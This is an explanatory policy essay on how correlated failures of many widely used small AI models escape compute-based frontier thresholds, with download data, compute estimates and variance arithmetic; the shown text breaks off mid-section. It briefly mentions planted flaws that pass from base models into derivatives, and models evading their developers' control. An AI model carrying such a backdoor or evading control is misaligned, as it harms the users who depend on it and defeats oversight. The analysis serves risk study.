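# Aggregate and correlated risk from widely used AI models below frontier thresholds

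## What frontier thresholds select and what they assume

A frontier threshold is a legal cutoff, measured in computing power, above which an AI model or its developer takes on extra safety duties. The European Union and three American states have set such thresholds. They are based on the idea that the largest models, which few companies can afford to train, pose the gravest dangers. Smaller models fall below the thresholds no matter how many people use them. Aggregate risk is the total expected harm from all deployments of AI models, along with how much that total could vary. It can matter even when a single deployment is nearly harmless, particularly if many deployments fail at the same moment. Failures are correlated when they coincide more often than independent failures would.

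### Models and the compute that goes into them

Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through it while an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is a total, not a speed; *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. One NVIDIA A100, a specialised AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed (Heim and Koessler 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take 1,000 such chips about a year, and 10^26 FLOP would take 10,000 chips the same time.

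Most of this work usually goes into pre-training, the long first training run on broad data. The result is a base model, a general model that others adapt for their own products. The statutes use "foundation model" or "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, and according to Heim and Koessler it usually takes around 1% of the compute used in pre-training. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. A model has open weights if its developer publishes the parameters, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. A derivative is a model made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging a base model.

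### The lines and the harms behind them

Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which make it a model with systemic risk. In the Act, "systemic risk" covers only risks specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under *Article 52*, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition, and they can rebut the presumption by arguing that the model, exceptionally, poses no such risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold.

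The state thresholds are ten times higher. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), in force since January 2026, covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figure, as does Illinois's SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster summarises in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Pozza, Scott and White give the same date for New York's.

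All three states reserve their strictest duties for a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company with a model above 10^26 must still publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and from 2028 Illinois will require them to hire independent auditors every year. The strictest state duties therefore depend on the model's compute and the company's revenue, not on how many people use the model. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, New York's legislators originally covered distilled models too but dropped them in March 2026.

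The laws also limit which harms count. In all three states, "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. New York's act does not count a fall in the value of shares as property damage, so it excludes a stock-market crash of any size.

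Suppose that a medical-records assistant built on a small model omitted the same allergy warning in hundreds of hospitals, and that sixty patients were seriously harmed over a year. The number of injuries would exceed the statutory threshold, but the case would meet almost none of the other criteria. The model is too small, the injuries are spread over a year, and the harm involved neither an attack by the model nor a loss of control over it.

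EU officials use a different list of risks. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose working groups were chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and others. Developers who sign its safety chapter must assess only four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattack; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. They must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights.

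### Why regulators count operations

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued for special rules on the most capable models in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), before any of these laws existed. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, that safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and that models spread quickly after release. A regulator therefore has to identify candidates for these rules before anyone knows what the models can do. They suggested initially looking at models trained with some very large amount of compute. They conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a statute, and they wanted frontier rules to be one part of a wider set of AI policies.

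Heim and Koessler gave the fuller defence of compute thresholds. A developer can calculate training compute cheaply and estimate it before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check the figure. The threshold is hard to evade because a developer who cuts compute to stay under it will generally end up with a weaker model. It also spares small firms, which cannot afford that much compute. These advantages matter a good deal to an agency with few staff, which can ask every developer for one number but cannot run weeks of tests on every new model. Heim and Koessler wanted to use compute only as an initial filter that triggers notification and closer testing. They did not want it to determine which safeguards a developer must adopt, and they thought most AI rules should not depend on compute at all.

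The 10^26 threshold first appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. Maldonado notes that no model on the market had crossed it at the time. The research organisation Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold was a sensible first filter, and it is hard to think of another number that a regulator could have known before a training run began.

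### Three claims inside one number

A compute threshold finds the models that most deserve scrutiny only if three claims hold: more training compute makes a model more capable, more capability makes the possible harm more severe, and regulators can judge risk by examining one model at a time. Van der Geest (2025), in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, treats the first two as distinct assumptions and disputes both. The third gets less attention, probably because it is implicit in the idea of a threshold for models.

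Training a model with more compute makes it more capable, at least while methods stay fixed. Researchers have found scaling laws, which show that a model's prediction error falls regularly as its training compute rises. Particular skills improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and that performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and the same article cites estimates that they halve it every nine months. Over three years that would be a factor of 16, so a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model with roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the European and Californian thresholds. Distillation can be a quicker way to get the same capability with less compute.

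The natural remedy for these defects is to measure capability better. Maldonado proposes a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which officials would update as the technology advances. But even a perfect capability test would miss a model that is very widely used but mediocre by every measure.

Capability is a good guide to severity for the harms that the statutes name. A model that cannot help anyone build a weapon, for example, adds little to the risk of that weapon. Capability is a weaker guide when the damage comes from how an institution uses a system. Van der Geest gives the example of the Dutch tax agency, which looked for benefits fraud with a risk-profiling algorithm that needed little computing power. The algorithm weighed attributes such as dual nationality and income. The agency applied this one crude rule to families across the country and acted on the results, and its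 wrongful accusations led to unjust debt collection, family separations and suicides.

Aggregate risk most seriously challenges the assumption that regulators can judge each model on its own. If 10,000 firms each rely on a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error on any given day, an average of ten firms will have an error each day. When the errors are independent, the daily number stays close to ten. When all the systems share one flaw that appears under the same conditions, every firm fails together about once in three years, and no firm fails on the other days. An evaluator who tests one system, however thoroughly, will find the same 1 in 1,000 error rate in both cases and can't tell them apart, because the difference is whether the other systems fail at the same time. That difference doesn't depend on capability or training compute.

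The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* partly addresses this. It lists reach among the characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk under the AI Act, and it names the number of users and interactions with other AI models among the possible sources of such risk. But the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and signatories assess the risks "stemming from the model". Reach therefore counts only as a factor that increases the risk from a single model, and only if that model already falls under the regime.

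One defense of compute thresholds is that they may cover the most widely used models even though they aren't designed to. Heim and Koessler expected more capable models to attract more users and heavier reliance, which would make training compute a rough proxy for reach too. Whether the thresholds do cover these models is an empirical question, and the answer could change as small models get cheaper and better. Heim and Koessler also suggested combining training compute with the number of users to capture the most widely used models, but noted that nobody can count a model's users before it is released.

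The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also accepts that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks under the AI Act through reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through longer tasks). California's legislators accept in the findings of Senate Bill 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. But they were concerned about smaller models causing the same single-incident catastrophes, not about many small failures adding up.

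### Jernite's objection and the mechanisms behind it

The complaint that widely used products escape scrutiny is nearly as old as the thresholds. Yacine Jernite, who works on policy at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, made it in 2024 while California was considering SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. In SecurityWeek's *How Do You Know When AI is Powerful Enough to be Dangerous?*, Jernite accepted that the compute metric was chosen in good faith, but said that developers were doing more with smaller models and that the potential harms of more widely used products would not trigger the bill's scrutiny. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, conceded that the thresholds might not capture exactly what their supporters wanted, but he thought this was a poor argument for doing nothing.

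Jernite went further that December in Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a comment on the first draft of the EU code. In its account, systemic harm comes mainly from ubiquity, as companies put immature AI into unsuitable settings at unprecedented scale and people get hurt without anyone intending it. One example is a global outage caused by faulty AI-written code, like the 2024 CrowdStrike failure, in which a defective security update crashed computers around the world. Another is the compounded effect on one group of people when several AI-supported services fail them at once.

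The objection has weak spots. Hugging Face speaks for small and open developers, who would gain from lighter duties on models. The CrowdStrike case is an analogy from ordinary software, and the post has no measurements of AI systems failing together. Jernite also dismissed weapons risks as remote and loss of control as speculative, but the argument about reach does not depend on either claim. The code's drafters were not persuaded enough to keep discrimination at scale as a category of risk. It was one of six categories in their first draft and is not among the final four, though non-discrimination remains among the examples that signatories should consider.

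Maldonado would keep the frontier category narrow and leave discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data to laws on how people use AI systems. This division is reasonable as long as those laws can cover a failure that thousands of users share.

Such a failure can happen only if something links the deployments, and four mechanisms could do so. None of them requires a model trained with anywhere near 10^25 FLOP, and all four can also affect a frontier model with enough users.

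- **Correlated errors.** Systems from different companies get the same cases wrong, so that an applicant whom one employer's software wrongly rejects is likely to meet the same result at the next employer.
- **Inherited faults.** A flaw in a base model, accidental or planted, passes into the derivatives that other developers build on it, often without their knowledge.
- **Interaction.** Automated systems respond to one another's actions, as when trading programs sell because other programs are selling, and harm can follow even if each one works as its designers intended.
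- **Delegation.** Institutions let automated systems make or carry out decisions that people used to make, and if they do this in bulk, fewer people are left who might notice an error before it has reached everyone.

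## Which models are used most and where they fall against the thresholds

Checking Heim and Koessler's expectation that the most capable models attract the most users requires data on each model's usage and training compute. For open-weight models, Hugging Face publishes download counts, and developers usually disclose enough to calculate the compute. The companies that sell the leading closed models disclose much less, so the evidence is weakest for the models that probably have the most users.

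### Downloads of open models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about 75% of downloads. The 7 to 9 billion range had the largest share, at 33.8%, followed closely by the 1 to 5 billion range. These models are small, since the largest open models now have more than a trillion parameters. By May 2026, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 152 million downloads, while the largest model in the same family, with 405 billion parameters, had 21 million. The most downloaded model, with 207 million, was a 2-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that reads both images and text.

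Alibaba's Qwen models also became the usual starting point for other developers. Developers who upload a derivative model to Hugging Face can tag it with the model they built it from. Lambert and Brand used these tags to calculate that Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while the share of Meta's Llama fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. The February 2026 figure for Qwen may be unusually high because Alibaba released a new generation that month, but Qwen's share had been around 40% or more since May 2025. If derivatives inherit flaws from their base model, a flaw in Qwen could now affect a large part of the open ecosystem.

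Downloads are a poor measure of use. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, including those from bots and from automated software tests that repeatedly fetch the same small model. They report that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, partly because of automated testing. The counts can also be too low, because a company that downloads a model once and runs it for a million customers adds only one download. Automated traffic may inflate the counts for some large models too, since the basic version of Llama-3.1-405B has five times as many downloads as the version Meta tuned to follow instructions, though most people would want the tuned one.

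Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this noise in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. They used Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025, counted at most one download per user per day, and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. Their sample of 851,000 models also includes image generators, speech recognisers and text classifiers, most of which Lambert and Brand left out. In this sample, the average size of a downloaded model grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, pulled up by a minority of very large models. The median grew only from 326 million to 406 million, so half of all downloads in 2025 were of models with about 400 million parameters or fewer.

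The counting rules also affect which developer ranks higher. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Longpre and colleagues put the Chinese company DeepSeek at 9.6% of downloads and Qwen at 4.6%, whereas in Lambert and Brand's data Qwen has several times as many downloads as DeepSeek. Some of the gap arises because the two teams covered different periods, and some because of groups such as lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers and took 16.4% of downloads in the same year. Automated traffic to small Qwen models probably contributes too. The exact figure of 75% is therefore unreliable, but the broader finding that most downloads go to small models seems sound, since the median model size was tiny even after Longpre and colleagues had cleaned the data.

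### The compute behind the popular models

A standard approximation gives the training compute of a language model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust each parameter during training takes about four more.

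Take Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and 63 million downloads. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) confirms that Alibaba trained every model in the family on about 36 trillion tokens, so the calculation is:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a sixth of the EU threshold and under a fiftieth of the Californian one. To reach the EU threshold, Alibaba would have had to train the model on about 208 trillion tokens, nearly six times as many as it used, and 36 trillion is already a lot for a model of this size. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) lists about 15 trillion training tokens for Llama-3.1-8B and about 4 trillion for the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, both of which are also popular small models. The same formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for the Llama model and roughly 10^23 for the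 Gemma model, which is a hundredth of the EU threshold.

Many of the largest open models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters on each token, so the formula counts only those active parameters. Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters but only 22 billion active ones, and training it took about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. Qwen3-32B, which uses all 32 billion of its parameters on every token, took the most training compute in the family at 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so every Qwen3 model is below the EU threshold.

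Alibaba also distilled the small Qwen3 models from larger ones, and the formula leaves out the compute used to train those larger models. Including the compute for one of them would not change the result, since the pre-training compute of the 235-billion-parameter model and Qwen3-8B adds up to about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP had 33 entries in mid-2025. The open ones included Llama-3.1-405B, Mistral Large 2, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B. The table below compares Llama-3.1-405B with other open models. The compute figure for Llama-3.1-405B is from Epoch AI, and the rest are calculated with the formula. The download counts are Lambert and Brand's from May 2026.

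| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of EU threshold | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1% | 108 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7% | 152 million |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 17% | 63 million |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 48% | 4 million |
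| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10^24 | 69% | 34 million |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% | 21 million |

Newer open models are reaching the EU threshold. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a model with 32 billion active parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens in 2025, which would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek's model card gives "more than 32T" training tokens, and 32 trillion would mean 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 94% of the EU threshold. The model would cross the threshold at about 34 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek also trained it further after the main run, so it could be on either side.

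Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, is very probably above the EU threshold and almost certainly below the Californian one. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), says the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and is the first open model of that size. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters. With that many, the model would cross the EU threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens, hardly more than Moonshot used for its predecessor, and the Californian threshold after 160 trillion.

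These large models account for few of the downloads. Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size ranges, and these seventy models have about 2.35 billion downloads in total. Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral Large 2, including their later versions, account for about 34 million, or 1.5%. Epoch AI's list is too old to cover the newest large models, but even if all of the seventy with more than 100 billion parameters exceeded the EU threshold, which several certainly do not, they would account for only 8% of the downloads.

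### Paid use and chatbots

Measuring how much text models process gives different results. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a company that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of open and closed models. Closed models handled about 70% of the tokens on average in the year to November 2025, though open models had reached about a third by the end. Among open models, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share to larger ones. Lambert and Brand found the same preference for large models in OpenRouter's data. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, then its flagship models, made up as much as 75.6% of open-model tokens in June 2025. A 309-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi went from nothing to 27.2% within about a month of its release, although it accounted for very few Hugging Face downloads.

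This is good evidence that small models don't dominate everywhere, but weaker evidence that the thresholds cover the models people use, because a model can have many parameters and still fall below a threshold. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 each have 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active. To reach the EU threshold, DeepSeek would have had to train each on about 45 trillion tokens, more than Alibaba used for any Qwen3 model.

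OpenRouter's data also shows heavy use of the cheaper, faster models that large companies sell alongside their flagships. In late 2025, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 handled more tokens than any other reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before answering), and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked third. Early in the year, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini was one of a few models that handled most requests in which a model used outside software. The companies don't publish the size or training compute of these models. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below 10^25 FLOP because they are small, and the same reasoning would apply to gpt-4o-mini. Whether Grok Code Fast 1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are also below it is unknown. A company with a flagship above the threshold may therefore get much of its usage from a model below it.

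There are good reasons not to treat OpenRouter as a sample of all AI use. Aubakirova and colleagues note that people often run small models on their own machines, which OpenRouter's data does not cover, so total use of small models may have grown even as their share on the platform fell. Mozilla.ai's *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* makes the same point and lists on-device translation, summarisation and local data processing as likely uses, but it does not count them, and it promotes a Mozilla product for tracking local use. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter but rejected it because they thought its user base was too narrow and its figures were skewed towards models that developers cannot get through another service.

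Tokens are also a bad unit for counting decisions. By late 2025 programming made up more than half of OpenRouter's traffic, and programming requests often contain over 20,000 tokens of input. A system that sorts insurance claims might need 500 tokens for each one, so a single coding request would use as many tokens as forty claim decisions. Small models suit short, repetitive jobs like this, so their share of tokens probably understates their share of decisions, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

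None of these sources covers conversations inside ChatGPT or the other large chatbots. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier research that put closed models at 80% of use and 95% of revenue, and a few companies supply most of those models. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year, and 3.6 × 10^25 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

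Epoch AI inferred both figures from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly placing the model above the EU threshold, when the actual figure was 7.9 × 10^24. GPT-4o's estimate would stay above the EU threshold and below the Californian one even if it were off by a factor of 2.2 in either direction.

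Heim and Koessler's expectation therefore looks right for the main chatbots under EU law, but it looked wrong under the higher American thresholds, at least until 2025. Only two models on Epoch AI's list, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI called its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. Coverage should improve as companies train larger flagship models, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026. The expectation is wrong under both sets of laws for open models that people download and run themselves.

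### How fast capability reaches small models

Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, examined whether small models are too weak to matter even in large numbers, using the scores of more than 5,000 open language models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. Each score is an average over six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, reasoning and following instructions. For each date, Puri took the models above a given score and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For a score of 35%, that size shrank about tenfold in a year. The best model on the leaderboard scored 52%, so 35% was a middling standard. Puri accepted that developers may tune models to do well on benchmarks without making them much more useful.

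The thresholds are set in training compute, which does not necessarily fall tenfold when a model's size does. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Qwen3-8B performs about as well as the older Qwen2.5-14B, and Qwen3-32B about as well as Qwen2.5-72B. But Alibaba trained the newer models on 36 trillion tokens and the older ones on at most 18 trillion. By the formula, Qwen3-8B took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Qwen2.5-14B up to 1.5 × 10^24, while Qwen3-32B took 6.9 × 10^24 and Qwen2.5-72B up to 7.8 × 10^24. Alibaba matched the older models with smaller ones by training on more data, using roughly the same compute.

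The customer still saves a lot, because a model with half the parameters needs about half the computation each time someone uses it, which helps explain why small models spread. Other improvements do cut training compute. For example, Alibaba's mixture-of-experts models used a fifth as many active parameters as ordinary models trained on the same data and matched their performance.

Puri also estimated the hardware needed to misuse small models for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud or deepfakes. Puri took known past campaigns, broke each into the text, images and audio a model would have to generate, measured the work on one data-centre chip, and repeated the calculation under varying assumptions. Ten such chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, were more than enough for every campaign, even under the high estimates. This is good evidence that the price of hardware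 would not stop anyone, but it does not show that the campaigns would work, because Puri assumed that models under 30 billion parameters were good enough and conceded that nobody had fully proved it.

These cases all involve deliberate misuse, which is a different problem from many ordinary deployments failing together. Puri found that common legitimate work, such as detecting spam and predicting protein structures, needed more computation than any of the simulated campaigns, which matters for both problems. Regulators therefore can't rely simply on lowering their compute limits, because a limit low enough to stop the attackers would stop laboratories and businesses first.

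A theoretical argument suggests that small models will keep closing the gap. In Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, the "meek" models are those that a developer trains on a small fixed budget. The argument starts from a scaling law for L, a model's average error in predicting the next token, as a function of training compute C:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

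The 1.7 is error that no amount of compute removes. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the rest, so a developer gains less from each increase than from the one before.

Gundlach and colleagues then compare two developers who both start with $1,000, enough for 10^20 operations. For both, better chips multiply what a dollar buys by 1.4 each year, and better algorithms multiply it by a further 2.8. The leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year, while the meek developer's budget stays at $1,000. With these numbers, the gap in error between their models peaks at about 0.2 after a little over three years. After ten years it has fallen to about 0.09, although the leader is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much. Users who only run models catch up sooner, because the price of running a model of given quality has fallen faster than the cost of training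 one.

The data only partly support the theory. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best models at any price, the gap on a benchmark narrowed quickly. When they compared models by number of parameters, the gap stayed constant or grew, a result they called inconclusive. The theory also assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts at a task, or for contests in which a slight advantage decides who wins. Reinforcement learning is a large exception, since Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all used it on the models above. The gap in predicting text could easily shrink while the gap in what models can do grows.

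For the harms in the American statutes, a lasting gap is a good reason to keep watching the largest models. A dangerous capability will usually appear in them first, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that the interval before it spreads gives developers and regulators time to prepare. But the gap matters little for aggregate risk. A hospital that wants software to summarise records needs a model that is cheap and good enough, however far it is behind the best one. The download figures suggest that small models already meet this standard for many jobs, even if a large share of the downloads are automated. As these models improve, they will make fewer mistakes on each job, but institutions will probably also give them more jobs and check their work less often.

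## How small risks add up when failures are correlated

If institutions give small models more jobs and check them less, more of those jobs will go wrong. The damage will depend on how many failures there are and whether they happen at the same time. Insurers and lenders have long had to calculate this for floods and bad loans, and the same mathematics applies to AI systems of any size.

In the earlier example, 10,000 deployments each have a 0.1% chance of a serious failure on any given day. The average is ten failures a day whether or not the failures are correlated, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. If every failure does the same damage, correlation doesn't change the expected harm either. It does change the spread, meaning how far the number of failures on a particular day can be from the average.

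### The variance of many deployments

Let X be 1 on a day when a given deployment fails and 0 on any other day. Its mean is p = 0.001. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is:

σ² = p(1 − p) = 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.001

The covariance of two deployments is the average product of their deviations from the mean. Dividing it by σ² gives their correlation, ρ, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same days.

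To find the variance of the total number of failures, add up the distances of all N deployments and square the sum. Squaring produces N terms in which a deployment's distance multiplies itself, each averaging σ². It also produces N(N − 1) terms that pair two different deployments, each averaging ρσ². Therefore:

Variance of the total = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²

With 10,000 deployments there are 10,000 self-products and almost 100 million pairs, so even a small correlation can make the pairs contribute more than the self-products. If ρ differs from pair to pair, the ρ in the formula is the average over all pairs.

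The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about 3 when failures are independent. In that case, there are between 3 and 18 failures on 99 days out of 100, and a day with 30 or more would come about once in 11,000 years. The standard deviation rises to 100 when ρ is 0.1, and to 316 when all the deployments fail together.

Dividing the total by N gives the share of deployments that fail on a day, and dividing the variance by N² gives the variance of that share:

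Variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to describe AI traders in a market. The first term shrinks as N grows, which is why an insurer with many unrelated customers can predict its claims. The second term, ρσ², is the non-diversifiable floor. It doesn't contain N, so adding deployments doesn't reduce it. At ρ = 0.1 and 10,000 deployments, the floor is already more than a thousand times larger than the first term, so another million deployments would barely change the total.

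Another way to express the loss is to ask how many truly independent deployments would have the same variance. An average of n independent deployments has variance σ²/n. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for n gives the effective number of independent decision-makers:

Effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never passes it. At ρ = 0.1, ten thousand deployments vary about as much as ten independent ones, and so do a hundred million. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the formula to ten AI judges that chose the better of two answers. The judges were five language models, each given two styles of prompt, and the paper found that the panel was worth about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that a panel of nine different models was worth about 2.2.

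The table shows how quickly the spread grows. The mean is ten failures a day in every row.

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that a deployment fails on a day when another given one has failed | Standard deviation of daily failures | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 3 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 10 | 909 |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 32 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 100% | 316 | 1 |

The second column is calculated from the definition of ρ, which gives a conditional chance of p + ρ(1 − p) for failures like these. A correlation of 0.1 is a stronger assumption than it sounds when failures are rare, because one failure makes every other a hundred times more likely. The second row is more worrying, because the standard deviation more than triples even if a failure at one hospital only doubles the chance of a failure at another on the same day, from 0.1% to 0.2%.

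### Different disasters with the same correlation

A correlation of 0.1 could arise if ten base models each served 1,000 of the deployments, and each model had a flaw, unrelated to the others, that made all its deployments fail whenever it was triggered. On about one day in a hundred, 1,000 deployments would fail, and on the other days none would.

It could also arise if nine unrelated deployments failed on an average day and a flaw common to all 10,000 made them all fail once in 10,000 days, or about 27 years. The mean, the correlation and the standard deviation would be practically the same as with ten base models, but the worst day would be ten times as bad.

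The effective number therefore summarizes only the variance. Hossain and colleagues caution that it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. They also found that when errors cluster in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. To assess the worst day, a regulator would need to know which deployments fail together and how often, which an average over all pairs does not show.

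The same arithmetic applies when one supplier dominates. Suppose one base model had 69% of deployments, the share of new derivatives that Lambert and Brand found for Qwen in February 2026. If all of those deployments failed together, the effective number would be about 2, even if all the others were independent. This is an extreme case, because a derivative may not inherit every failure of its base model.

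### When the clustering does damage of its own

The harm from a failure often depends on how many others happen that day, which the calculations so far have ignored. Suppose that a human backup team takes over when an AI system fails, and that the country's teams can handle 100 failures a day. If failures are independent, the teams can almost always handle them all. If systems that share one of the ten base models fail together, about 1,000 systems fail at once on three or four days a year, and roughly 3,300 failures a year go unhandled. If all the systems fail together, about 3,600 failures a year go unhandled on average. The average number of failures is 3,650 a year in each case, but the expected harm rises from almost nothing to nearly what it would be without backup teams.

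Correlation between failures leaves expected harm unchanged only when the harm from each failure does not depend on whether others happen too. Where organisations share a limited backup, such as emergency staff, spare hospital beds or cash to cover withdrawals, correlation raises both the expected harm and its variability.

Correlation can also make failures easier to notice and repair. People notice 1,000 failures in a day, and one repair to the base model may fix them all, whereas ten unrelated failures a day could go on for years and need thousands of separate repairs. A shared fault may well be preferable for slow harms that people can put right later, such as wrong benefit payments, but the repair comes too late to help when the harm is immediate and permanent.

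### Why testing one deployment can't reveal it

To find out which row of the table is true, an evaluator has to compare different deployments on the same day or on the same inputs. A single deployment fails on 0.1% of days in every row, so the rows can't be told apart from one deployment's record, or by testing all 10,000 deployments one after another.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes a simulation in which limits on the harm from a single customer session did not detect a rise in correlated risk. Sriram Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, though they write in their own names. They simulated AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as sending payments. When they raised the chance of a harmful action at each step by half, the agents broke almost every limit. When they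 raised the correlation setting between sessions from 0.55 to 0.80, the agents broke none, because that change affects only the total harm across many agents.

A test of one system can still find a flaw that thousands of others share, and the developer can then fix it for everyone. But the test doesn't show how many others would have failed, and even full records from every deployment may not show this. If a flaw common to all of them causes failures on one day in 10,000, there is a 96% chance that a given year contains no such day. The records for that year would show about nine failures a day, all apparently unrelated.

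### Nagaraj and Lee's model of many agents

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance of default, the share of the debt they would lose, and the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this to an AI agent:

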